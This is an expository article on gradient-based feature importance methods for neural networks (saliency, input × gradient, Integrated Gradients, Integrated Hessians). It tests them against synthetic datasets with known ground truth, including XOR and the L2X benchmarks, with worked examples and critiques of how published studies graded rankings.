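# Testing gradient-based feature importance in neural networks on synthetic data with known answers

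## Input gradients as importance scores, and how a known answer tests them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's output is close to a target on a set of examples. The function's inputs are called features, and they might be the pixels of a photograph or the columns of a medical record. A trained network produces predictions without showing which features they depend on, and its weights are usually too numerous and entangled to read directly. Feature importance scores are meant to show this dependence by assigning a number to each feature. Engineers use them to debug models, and scientists use them to look for variables worth studying.

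Many of these scores start from the gradient, the set of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its inputs. Gradients are easy to compute, because training relies on the same kind of calculation and standard neural-network libraries provide it. It is harder to check whether they are a good guide to importance, because on real data nobody knows which inputs should rank highest. Researchers have therefore turned to synthetic problems, in which they write the rule that produces the target and so know which features enter it. If a score ranks pure noise above those features, the score may be flawed, the network may have learned something other than the rule, or the known answer may not match the quantity the score measures.

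### Four scores on one small function

The function f = 3a − 2b can stand in for a trained network with two features. For the example a = 1, b = 2, its output is 3 − 4 = −1.

The **input gradient** of a feature is the partial derivative of the output with respect to that feature, taken at the example:

∂f/∂xᵢ at x

The input gradient for a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. It is 3 for a and −2 for b.

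**Saliency** is the absolute value of the input gradient, so it is 3 for a and 2 for b. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied it to deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, noting that Baehrens and colleagues had applied a similar technique to other classifiers in 2010. They argued that the size of a weight is a natural measure of a pixel's importance in a linear model, and they treated the network as roughly linear near a given image. A large derivative then means that a small change to the pixel changes the class score a lot. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, instead use "saliency" for the signed derivative.

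**Input × gradient** multiplies each feature's value by its input gradient:

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

That gives 1 × 3 = 3 for a and 2 × (−2) = −4 for b. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) reported that this multiplication improved saliency maps considerably, and described the product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. The estimate is exact in this example. Setting b to zero raises the output from −1 to 3, so b's value was lowering the output by 4.

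**Integrated Gradients** replaces the gradient at the example with an average of gradients. It needs a baseline x′, a reference input from which to measure each feature's contribution:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point inside the integral moves in a straight line from the baseline to the example. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature has moved. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan gave a first version in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) and the version now in general use in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). In practice, programs approximate the integral by evaluating the gradient at 20 to 300 points. The gradients of 3a − 2b are 3 and −2 everywhere on the line, so with a zero baseline the scores are again 3 and −4.

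| Score at a = 1, b = 2 | a | b | Larger in absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 3 | −2 | a |
| Saliency | 3 | 2 | a |
| Input × gradient | 3 | −4 | b |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 3 | −4 | b |

The contributions in the last two rows add up to −1, the output at the example minus the output at the baseline. A method whose contributions always add up to this difference has a property called completeness. Integrated Gradients has it for practically any network, while input × gradient has it for linear functions but not in general. For f = ab at a = b = 1, input × gradient assigns 1 to each feature, a total of 2, although the output rises by only 1 from the zero baseline. Integrated Gradients assigns one half to each. Completeness also lets us read a score of −4 as a decrease of four units in the output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients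 Attribution Method* (2023) likewise says that the property "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions".

Even on a linear function, the scores can rank features differently. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) gives the example of someone who invests $100,000 in x₁ and $1,000 in x₂, with forecast capital C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so they rank x₂ first, which is correct for deciding where to invest the next dollar. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives contributions of $105,000 and $10,000 (the paper prints the second as $1,000, which is inconsistent with its own total of $115,000). These rank x₁ first, correctly identifying the source of most of the capital.

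Units account for part of the gap. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis et al., 2022) points out that a gradient is measured in units of output per unit of input, whereas a contribution is measured in units of output. If b is a length and an analyst converts it from metres to centimetres, its value changes from 2 to 200 and its gradient from −2 to −0.02, but its contribution is still −4. Rankings by saliency are therefore hard to interpret unless the features share a scale.

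### Flat regions and the choice of baseline

Input × gradient and Integrated Gradients also give different scores on nonlinear functions. The standard example in Sundararajan and colleagues' 2017 paper is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so saliency and input × gradient are zero too, even though x is the only input. Integrated Gradients instead averages the gradient along the line from a zero baseline to x = 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying that by the change in x, which is 2, gives a score of 1, equal to the whole change in the output.

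This flattening, or saturation, is common in large networks. The 2016 paper scaled the brightness of thirty random photographs from zero to its true value and tracked an image classifier's score for its top class. The score levelled off for every image, and for most of them it had done so by a fifth of full brightness. It is therefore common for a feature that matters to have a near-zero gradient, and any test that grades gradients at single examples must account for this.

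Integrated Gradients avoids this failure, but its scores depend on the baseline. Suppose the average example has a = 2, b = 2, and the analyst uses it as the baseline for 3a − 2b instead of zeros. The score for a becomes (1 − 2) × 3 = −3, and the score for b becomes zero because b is the same in the example and the baseline. The scores sum to −3, which is again the change in output, since the function equals 2 at the new baseline. Changing only the baseline has reversed the sign of a's score and reduced b's score to zero.

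Input × gradient doesn't let the analyst choose a baseline. It implicitly uses a reference of all zeros, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) note in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. What zero means depends on how the analyst prepared the data. Many tests standardise the features by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its spread, so zero stands for the average example. In raw units, zero may be an impossible value. When the analyst can choose a baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) recommend an input at which the network's output is near zero, such as a black image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field's assumptions, list the population mean and an average over baselines drawn from the training data as other common options. They also warn that the straight line from the baseline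 to the input can cross regions where the network never saw any data and where its gradients are more or less arbitrary.

### What a negative score means

In the worked example, three of b's four scores are negative. The negative input gradient means that the output would fall if b rose a little from its current value. The negative input × gradient and Integrated Gradients scores mean that b has lowered the output by being 2 instead of 0.

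These two meanings agree only because b is positive. At b = −2 the input gradient is still −2, but the contribution is +4 and the output is 7. On a curved function they can conflict even when the input is positive. For example, the gradient of f(x) = x(3 − x) is 3 − 2x, which is −1 at x = 2, so raising x slightly lowers the output. But the output is 2 at x = 2 and 0 at a baseline of zero, so Integrated Gradients gives x a score of +2. Input × gradient gives −2, because it applies the slope at x = 2 to the whole interval from 0 to 2.

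Neither meaning indicates whether the feature matters. If we add a third feature c that the function ignores, all its scores are zero. A program that sorts input × gradient from highest to lowest will then print a (3), c (0), b (−4). A reader who assumes the most important features come first will keep c, which has no effect, and discard b, the largest contributor. Sorting by absolute value fixes this, and several of the disputes over synthetic tests depend on whether somebody did it.

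In classification, the sign of a score also depends on which output the analyst differentiates, because a feature that supports one class counts against a competing class. Mamalakis and colleagues (2022) computed importance scores for a network that sorts maps of the atmosphere by how many atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moisture) they contain. For a map with two rivers, the scores for the class "two or more" and the scores for the class "zero" formed roughly the same pattern with opposite signs.

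Higgs and colleagues measured how much the sign matters. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations from 1963 that serve as a standard model of chaos, and compared seven importance scores. When they kept the signs, the input gradient was almost uncorrelated with input × gradient and its close relatives, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. Removing the signs raised the correlation to as much as 0.35. The scores therefore partly agreed on magnitude but hardly at all on sign, as expected if a minus sign means something different in each.

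### From single examples to a ranking of features

The scores described so far are local, meaning that each belongs to one example. Most synthetic tests need a global score, which is one number per feature for the whole dataset, obtained by averaging the local scores. The average can be a **signed mean**, which keeps the signs of the local scores, or a **mean absolute value**, which removes them before averaging. (Ancona and colleagues use "local" and "global" differently, to distinguish gradients from contributions relative to a baseline.)

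Suppose the dataset for 3a − 2b consists of the examples (1, 2) and (−1, −2). The input × gradient scores for a and b are 3 and −4 on the first example and −3 and 4 on the second, so both signed means are zero, while the mean absolute values are 3 and 4. The signed mean of input × gradient is zero for any linear model on standardised data, however large the weights, because each feature averages zero. The signed mean of the input gradient is still 3 for a and −2 for b, because the slope of a linear function is constant. In the XOR problem, the effect of one feature reverses with the value of the other, so the gradients themselves cancel when averaged.

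Taking the absolute value after averaging does not help when the average is zero, because the result is still zero. Sarpong and Commey make the general point, while discussing a score that averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, that the mean of absolute values is a different quantity from the absolute value of the mean.

The mean absolute value can also score an irrelevant feature as highly as a relevant one. Suppose a feature is generated independently of the target and every other input, but a trained network still gives it some stray weight, so that its gradient is +0.5 on half of the examples and −0.5 on the rest. Its signed mean is zero, as it should be, but its mean absolute value is 0.5. A relevant feature whose effect reverses with context can produce the same two values. Neither average then distinguishes the relevant feature from the irrelevant one, and a ranking will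 succeed only if the network's stray weights are small. Testing any global score therefore partly measures how well the network was trained.

### Why real data cannot supply the answer

Before synthetic tests became common, researchers mostly checked scores by comparing them with human judgement or by deleting inputs. Simonyan and colleagues turned their saliency maps into boxes around objects and entered them in a 2013 localisation contest, where the boxes were wrong 46.4% of the time. That is respectable for a network trained without boxes, but it doesn't measure the quality of the saliency scores alone. A bad box could come from the score, from the separate procedure that grew highlighted pixels into a region, or from a network that recognises an object partly by its surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) describe a photograph of a butterfly on a leaf in which the leaf pixels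 also received credit. A grader with a box around the butterfly would mark that credit as an error, but couldn't tell from the photograph whether the credit was actually wrong.

Deletion, which removes the high-scoring pixels to see whether the classifier's score drops, looks more objective. In their 2016 paper, the same researchers examined a photograph that a classifier had labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. Most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out these areas raised the classifier's score slightly, to 0.9966, and the researchers concluded that the gradients had highlighted the wrong pixels. That conclusion is persuasive for this image, but deletion is weaker as a general method, because the classifier's score may drop simply because a photograph with parts blacked out is unlike anything in the training data. By 2017 the researchers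 had concluded that no empirical test they could think of separated errors caused by the altered data, the network and the importance score. They turned instead to axioms, which are properties that any sound importance score should have, such as completeness.

### Different kinds of known answer

Researchers know how synthetic data were generated, but they still have to choose a ground truth, the answer against which they grade the scores. Published tests have used at least three kinds of ground truth.

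The simplest known answer is a list of the features that generated the target. If the target depends on a and b, and the other fifty columns are random numbers, a good ranking puts a and b first. The list applies to the whole dataset and doesn't give the size or sign of each feature's effect.

A more demanding answer gives each feature's contribution to each output. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, obtained such answers by building the target as a sum of separate functions, one per feature:

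y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C_d(x_d)

The contribution of feature i to an output is then Cᵢ(xᵢ), sign included. The output is defined as a sum because once features interact, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) give the example of the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, while an older rule from economics, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could switch from baseline to actual value, gives each input one half. Both divisions add up to the full output, and they call a preference between them "somewhat subjective". A test that used either division as the ground truth would count the other as wrong only because of that choice.

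An additive target still leaves a choice of what the scores should measure. Mamalakis and colleagues (2022) use the function sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) at the point (0, 0) to show how gradients and contributions differ. The gradients are 1 and 0, whereas the two terms of the sum are 0 and 1, so the ranking is reversed. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would give both features a score of zero, because the example is the baseline. Those scores are correct as a measure of change from the baseline, but the score for X₂ is wrong if the terms of the sum are the standard. The two standards agree only when each term Cᵢ is zero at the baseline.

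The remaining kind of known answer describes which inputs the trained network depends on, and how strongly, rather than which features matter in the data. This is the fairest standard for a gradient, because a gradient is a property of the network. Integrated Gradients satisfies the dummy axiom, which requires a score of exactly zero for any input that has no effect on the function. The axiom does not guarantee a zero score for a feature that is irrelevant in the data, because the network may have learned to use that feature by overfitting. Since the scores are meant to uncover what a trained network depends on, getting an independent answer usually requires setting the weights by hand.

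These answers can differ even when the network predicts perfectly. Suppose the target is 3a − 2b, but b equals a in every training example. The target then equals a, so a network that computes f = a makes no errors. Its input gradients are 1 for a and 0 for b. These describe the network exactly, but they don't match the generating formula's coefficients of 3 and −2, and they make b look irrelevant. Suppressor variables create the opposite mismatch. They are unrelated to the target but help cancel noise in another input, so a good network will use them even though a list of features related to the target would omit them.

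The Lorenz-63 study shows a milder version of the gap in a network whose forecasts accounted for 99.99% of the variance in held-out data. Because the governing equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could compute the system's true derivatives without using the network. They used these derivatives to calculate separate references for the input gradient, input × gradient and Integrated Gradients. The network's scores could differ most from these references where its forecasts were most accurate. High accuracy on a synthetic problem is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the underlying rule, so a mismatch between the scores and that rule is also weak evidence that the scores misrepresent the network.

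### How researchers grade a ranking

Suppose a problem has five features, of which a and b generated the target and c, d and e are noise. Their mean absolute scores might be 3.0 for a, 0.9 for c, 0.8 for b, 0.2 for d and 0.1 for e.

One measure is the share of relevant features among the top k, where k is usually the number of relevant features. Here the top two are a and c, and only one of them is relevant, so the score is 50%. A random ranking would score 40% on average in this example, but only 0.1% if the two relevant features were among 2,000 in total, so a score of 50% can be poor in one test and excellent in another.

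The median rank of the relevant features is 2, since a is first and b is third. A perfect ranking would give 1.5. When a relevant feature lands just below the top-k cutoff, median rank penalizes it less than the top-k share does.

Rank correlation compares the whole ordering of features with the known one, and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. It needs a known answer that gives the size of each feature's importance. If the true importances are 3 for a, 2 for b and zero for the rest, the correlation here is 0.67. Ranking b second would raise it only to 0.89, because the three noise features tie in the known answer but almost never tie in the scores.

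The share of importance given to irrelevant features is (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1) ÷ 5.0, or 24%. Unlike the other measures, this share depends on the size of the scores, so it penalises scores that rank every feature correctly but give a lot of weight to irrelevant ones.

None of these measures accounts for direction. If the known answer has signs, a test can also report sign agreement, the share of scores whose sign matches the reference. Higgs and colleagues leave out the quarter of entries with the smallest reference values, reasoning that numerical noise determines their signs.

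The sign of a score can also affect the grade by accident. If b's global score had been −0.8 and the test had sorted by signed value, b would have fallen from third place to last. The median rank of the relevant features would then be 3, the same as shuffling gives on average.

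## Two-feature XOR: hand calculation and a trained network

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is a rule with two inputs, each on or off. The output is 1 if exactly one input is on, and 0 if both or neither are. A hallway light with a switch at each end works this way, because the effect of flipping one switch depends on the position of the other.

If the four combinations are equally common, one input alone doesn't help predict the output. The output is 1 half of the time whether a is on or off, but the two inputs together determine it completely. In *A study of local optima for learning feature interactions using neural networks*, Guo and Barbu (2020) call such interactions "not visible in any marginal statistics", meaning statistics that relate one feature at a time to the target. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish two kinds of statistical irrelevance. A feature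 is marginally null if it is independent of the target, and conditionally null if it adds no information for someone who already knows all the other features. Each XOR input is marginally null but not conditionally null. The ground truth for an XOR test is therefore that both features matter, and matter equally, since swapping them leaves the rule unchanged.

### Inputs coded −1 and +1

Suppose an analyst codes "off" as −1 and "on" as +1, and a network computes f = −ab. The output is +1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they match. The gradient of f is −b with respect to a and −a with respect to b, so each feature's gradient depends only on the other feature.

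Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline follows the line (αa, αb), on which the gradient for a is −αb. This gradient averages −b/2, and multiplying by a gives −ab/2, half of the output. The other half goes to b.

| a | b | Output | Input gradient (a, b) | Input × gradient (a, b) | Integrated Gradients (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −½, −½ |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
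| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | −½, −½ |
| Signed mean | | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Mean absolute value | | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |

All the local scores are nonzero, so every method detects both features at every point. But each feature's signed mean is zero, the same as for a feature the network ignores. If a trained network had a constant gradient of 0.01 for an irrelevant feature, ranking by signed mean would put that feature above both a and b. Ranking by mean absolute value avoids this because the relevant features score 1 or ½.

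The sign of each feature's score in the table depends on the values of both features. When a is 1, its Integrated Gradients score is +½ if b is −1 and −½ if b is 1.

### Inputs coded 0 and 1

With "off" coded as 0 and "on" as 1, the function f = a + b − 2ab produces the XOR outputs. Its gradient is 1 − 2b with respect to a and 1 − 2a with respect to b. The zero baseline now means that both inputs are off.

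| a | b | Output | Input gradient (a, b) | Input × gradient (a, b) | Integrated Gradients (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Signed mean | | ½ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ¼, ¼ |
| Mean absolute value | | ½ | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ¼, ¼ |

The gradients are the same as before, but the contributions differ. At (1, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to a and nothing to b, even though changing b to 1 would change the output from 1 to 0. The score for b is zero because b has not moved from its baseline, a property that Sarpong and Commey call missingness. This score correctly describes how the output rose from its value at (0, 0), since only a changed, but it wrongly suggests that the prediction does not depend on b. Here the input gradient of −1 for b is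 the better guide to which inputs the prediction depends on.

At (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero. The gradient for each falls steadily from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the input, so its average is zero. Any method that satisfies completeness and treats interchangeable features alike must also give zero to each, because the output equals the baseline output and the two scores must therefore add up to zero.

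The recoding moved the zero baseline from halfway between off and on to fully off, but left the XOR rule unchanged. With the 0/1 coding, a baseline of (½, ½) makes the two features' scores equal again. Each gets ¼ at (1, 0), where the output has risen from ½ to 1, and −¼ at (1, 1). Sarpong and Commey show the same dependence on the baseline with the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), and consider each answer valid for its own baseline. Integrated Gradients gives the features equal credit from a zero baseline, but from (1, 0) it assigns 1 to x₂ and nothing to x₁.

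The same problem occurs with image classifiers. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) explains that Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline fails to highlight black regions of an object even when they contribute to the classification. One response is Expected Gradients, which averages the scores over many baselines taken from the data. If the baselines are the four XOR points, this average is ¼ for each feature at (1, 0) and −¼ for each at (1, 1), the same as with the midpoint baseline, so both kinds of misleading zero disappear.

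### Interaction scores

In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) used XOR with 0/1 coding to argue that scores for single features are not enough. They applied Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline to a neural network that represents XOR, and both features scored zero at (0, 0) and at (1, 1). The scores therefore don't distinguish (0, 0), where neither input differs from the baseline, from (1, 1), where both do and their effects cancel.

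Their remedy, Integrated Hessians, applies Integrated Gradients twice. The score for a is a function of a and b, so the same method can divide it between the two features. For f = a + b − 2ab, the score for a is a − ab. Applying Integrated Gradients to this gives a self term of a − ab/2 and an interaction term of −ab/2. At (1, 1) these are ½ and −½, and the score for b splits in the same way. The total for each feature is still zero, but the two parts show an individual effect that the interaction cancels.

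For two different features i and j, the general interaction score is:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ at (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

The second derivative inside the integral measures how quickly the slope for one feature changes as the other changes. In the XOR formula it is −2 everywhere, and the average of αβ is ¼, which gives −½ again. Janizek and colleagues' network produced the same pattern with larger values. At (1, 1), the self terms were 5.48 and the interaction terms were −5.48, and at (0, 0) all terms were zero.

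Taking the second derivative at the example itself, without the integral, would have failed. The network's output is flat around all four points, so every second derivative there is zero. In a ReLU network, second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, so Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation called SoftPlus before computing the scores, which does not require retraining.

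The flatness also limits what we can infer about trained networks from the hand calculation. Four training points determine the outputs at the corners of a square but not the slopes there. Both partial derivatives of −ab have magnitude 1 at each corner, while a network that fits the same four labels equally well can have gradients near zero there.

Integrated Hessians solves only part of the problem. At (1, 0), every term that involves b is still zero, because each is multiplied by b's distance from the baseline. The self terms are also hard to interpret. Janizek and colleagues describe a self term as a feature's main effect after removing its interactions. But for f = −ab with a zero baseline, the self terms and interaction terms all equal −ab/4, even though the function is purely an interaction. This is not an unusual case, since *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025), which also builds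 on Integrated Gradients, uses a product of two features as its prototype of an interaction.

Janizek and colleagues simulated a regression problem with ten features and 20 pairwise interactions, and trained a network whose predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the target. Integrated Hessians identified the most strongly interacting pairs better than the faster rules of thumb they tested, and about as well as two much slower methods.

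### A network trained on noisy XOR

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, tested importance scores on a network that had learned XOR from data. Each example has ten features, all independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the label depends only on the product of the first two. The paper gives the probability of label 1 only up to a constant factor, as proportional to exp(X₁X₂). *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (2022), which reuses the data, has a complete rule:

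P(Y = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(X₁X₂))

The log-odds of label 1 (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of label 0) are then −X₁X₂. This is the function −ab from the hand calculation, except that the inputs can now take any value.

Chen and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers and used six methods to rank the features in each of 10,000 examples. Two of the methods were saliency and input × gradient, which they call "Taylor". The others were:

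- DeepLIFT, which compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences back to the features.
- SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, the order-averaging division of credit from economics.
- LIME, which perturbs the example and fits a linear model to the network's responses.
- Learning to Explain, or L2X, their own method. It trains one network to select a few features for each example and another to reproduce the original network's output from that selection.

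They did not include Integrated Gradients. They graded each example's ranking by the median rank of the relevant features. With two relevant features out of ten, a perfect ranking scores 1.5 and a random one averages 5.5.

DeepLIFT, SHAP and L2X did best on XOR, ahead of saliency, input × gradient and LIME. Chen and colleagues present the results as box plots without a table of values, which makes the order clear but not the size of the gaps. They also told L2X how many features to select, which helped it.

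### Why saliency can miss a relevant feature

The gradient of −X₁X₂ with respect to X₁ is −X₂, so the saliency of X₁ is |X₂| and does not depend on X₁. For example, when X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 0.1, the saliency is 0.1 for X₁ and 2 for X₂.

This would not matter if the network computed the rule exactly, because the eight irrelevant features would have zero gradients and X₁ would still rank second. But a trained network usually has some stray weights. If they give each irrelevant feature a gradient of 0.2, X₁ falls to tenth place and the median rank is 5.5, no better than a random ranking. At least one of the two relevant features lies within 0.2 of zero in about 29% of examples, so even small stray gradients can spoil many rankings.

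It is debatable whether the low score for X₁ is an error. When X₂ is 0.1, a small change in X₁ has little effect on the output, but the ground truth lists both features as relevant in every example. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish a derivative of zero at one point from a function that does not depend on the feature anywhere. At X₂ = 0 the derivative for X₁ is exactly zero, but the function depends on X₁ once X₂ moves away from zero. Chen and colleagues graded a measure of sensitivity at one point against a ground truth that describes the whole function.

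Input × gradient gives both relevant features the same score, −X₁X₂, so one cannot rank low unless the other does too. On the exact function, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and SHAP with a zero reference would give each relevant feature half that score, so all three methods would rank the features identically. SHAP still did better than input × gradient in the experiment, probably because the trained network differed from the exact function, for example by having slopes that change abruptly from one ReLU region to the next.

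The signs of the scores could also have affected the ranking by input × gradient. Chen and colleagues differentiate the output for "the selected class". If that is the class the network favours, both XOR features get positive scores in a well-trained network, but in their second dataset all the relevant features would get negative scores in many examples.

### Orange skin and the switch

That second dataset, called orange skin, has four relevant features. The complete version of its rule gives log-odds of 4 − (X₁² + X₂² + X₃² + X₄²), so label 1 is more likely near the origin. The features do not interact in this formula, but the gradient for each one is −2Xᵢ, which averages to zero over the dataset. Signed gradients can therefore cancel without interactions if a feature's slope changes sign.

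Input × gradient, by contrast, gives each relevant feature a score of −2Xᵢ² for label 1. This is never positive, so the signed mean is −2 for the relevant features and zero for the rest. Sorting from highest to lowest would put the four relevant features at the bottom. The same would happen within any single example where the selected class is label 1, the more likely label for 59% of examples. Chen and colleagues report that every method was close to optimal on this dataset, so they must have ranked input × gradient by absolute value, although the paper mentions absolute values only for saliency.

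Saliency's success here, after its weaker result on XOR, may be partly due to grading by median rank. In the orange skin data too, any feature with a value close to zero has a small gradient. But if one of the four relevant features falls to last place, their ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the median is 2.5, the same as for a perfect ranking. In the XOR data, if one of the two relevant features falls to last place, the median rises from 1.5 to 5.5.

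In the switch dataset, one feature determines which rule produces the label. That feature is drawn from a mixture of two normal distributions, centred at −3 and +3. Examples from the +3 distribution follow the orange skin rule on four of the other features, and those from the −3 distribution follow an additive rule on a different four. L2X did better than every other method.

A gradient is poorly suited to finding the switch. *RbX* (Lemhadri, Li and Hastie, 2022) gives the exact function for a version of this dataset. The function weights each of the two rules by the probability that the switch value came from that rule's group. At a switch value of 3, the slope of that probability is about one ten-millionth, so moving the switch slightly has practically no effect, even though moving it from 3 to −3 replaces the whole rule.

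L2X had a different difficulty with the switch. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) tested L2X on three datasets of this type, and it selected the switch feature only 24.3%, 31.2% and 61.5% of the time. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) attribute this to information leakage. L2X trains its two networks together and replaces unselected features with zeros. The pattern of zeros can then reveal which rule applies, so the second network can predict well without receiving the switch value. The median rank would not expose this failure, because with five relevant features it is 3 for a perfect ranking and still 3 if the switch is ranked last.

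The published ground truth for this dataset is also inconsistent. Chen and colleagues use features 2 to 5 for the upper group but then list them as the true features for the lower group. Lemhadri and colleagues number the features differently but make the same reversal. Their list also includes feature 9, which their formula does not use, instead of feature 10, the switch. These errors may be only in the text and not in the code. Anyone who graded rankings against the printed lists would mark correct ones as wrong.

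### The additive data and what an error rate can show

The remaining dataset, called nonlinear additive, uses the first four features. Up to sign, its log-odds are:

−100 sin(2X₁) + 2|X₂| + X₃ + exp(−X₄)

Chen and colleagues count all four features as relevant, and L2X again did best. But the sine term ranges from −100 to 100, while the other three terms together average about 3, and it accounts for 99.86% of the variance of the log-odds. A classifier that used only the sign of sin(2X₁) would choose the same label as the full formula in about 99% of examples.

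This undermines an assumption behind the experiment. Chen and colleagues write that they can "safely assume" from the network's error rate that it captured the important features and ignored the noise, but they do not give the error rate with that statement. A low error rate on the additive data would show that the network had learned X₁, but almost nothing about whether it had learned X₂, X₃ and X₄.

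If the network did ignore those three features, an importance score that described it perfectly would rank X₁ first and the other nine features in arbitrary order, for an average median rank of 4.75. A perfect grade is 2.5 and random ranking averages 5.5, so the accurate score would look poor because the network had not learned the three features. L2X learns only from the network's outputs, so its better result suggests that the network did learn something from the weaker features.

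Part of the assumption is safer for XOR. Neither feature alone predicts the label better than guessing, so a network that does better than guessing must have used both. It is harder to tell whether it also ignored the eight irrelevant features. If the labels are random draws from the stated probabilities, even a classifier that uses the exact rule is right only about 63% of the time. Stray weights on the irrelevant features would lower that figure only slightly, because they mostly change predictions for examples where the two labels are almost equally likely. These weights can still push a relevant feature down the saliency ranking. Training is also less reliable on harder versions of XOR. When Guo and Barbu used products of three or more features and added irrelevant inputs, different random starting weights led to solutions of very different quality.

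Lemhadri and colleagues removed the uncertainty about training by scoring the true probability function instead of a network. Gradients still performed poorly on the additive data. Over large regions, the probability is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1, and the gradients for all the features are zero. Since no network was involved, the failure comes from differentiating a saturated probability. The log-odds have nonzero gradients for the four relevant features almost everywhere and zero gradients for the other six, so saliency computed from the exact log-odds would have ranked the features perfectly.

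The factor of 100 was not part of the original problem. The 2018 dataset is a modification of a regression problem in Chen, Wainwright and colleagues (2017), in *Kernel Feature Selection via Conditional Covariance Minimization*, where the sine term was −2 sin(2X₁). That term has a variance of about 2, similar to those of the other terms. Ellinson and colleagues describe their 2026 data as the same datasets that Chen and colleagues used, but their version of the additive rule has the terms −10 sin(0.2X₇), |X₈|, X₉ and exp(−X₁₀). The change gives the other features much more influence:

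| Term | Share of log-odds variance, 2018 version | Share of log-odds variance, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 99.86% | 39% |
| Absolute value | 0.03% | 4% |
| Linear | 0.02% | 10% |
| Exponential | 0.09% | 47% |

Grades on the two versions are therefore not comparable. In the 2026 version, a network must use at least two of the four features to predict well, although it could still leave out the absolute-value term and predict almost as well.

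## Averaged gradients on four-class XOR and nonlinear regression

In *Feature Importance Ranking for Deep Learning*, Wojtas and Chen (2020) compared ten methods that produce a single ranking for a whole dataset. They used a four-class version of XOR and the original regression problem, with its smaller sine term. One of the methods, the averaged input gradient, is the mean of the input gradients at many examples. On both problems it missed relevant features that other methods found. Because the rules behind the data are public, we can calculate the average for a network that had learned them perfectly. This helps separate errors in the score from errors in the network.

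### The comparison and its results

All three synthetic datasets also appear in the 2017 kernel study by Chen and colleagues. Each has ten features, of which only three or four are relevant. In the XOR data, three features determine which of four classes an example belongs to. In the regression data, four features enter a formula for a numerical target. In the third dataset, the label depends on whether four features, taken as coordinates, place the example inside a hollow shell around the origin.

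Wojtas and Chen generated 512 training examples and 1,024 test examples for each problem. They used five-fold cross-validation, so each of the five runs left out a different fifth of the training data and trained on about 410 examples. Any two runs shared three quarters of their training data, so five successes are weaker evidence than five independent ones would be.

They kept the top five features from each ranking. The XOR data has three relevant features and the other two datasets have four, so the top five could include two irrelevant features for XOR, or one for the others, and still contain every relevant one. Five features chosen at random would include all the relevant ones with probability 1/12 for XOR and 1/42 for the other two datasets.

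| Method | How it chooses features | XOR | Regression | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wojtas and Chen's method | A second network learns which subsets of features help the first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Averaged input gradient | Mean gradient of a trained network | No | No | Yes |
| Deep feature selection | A network with one extra weight per input, and a penalty that shrinks those weights | Yes | No | Yes |
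| Forward selection | Adds one feature at a time to a network | No | Yes | Yes |
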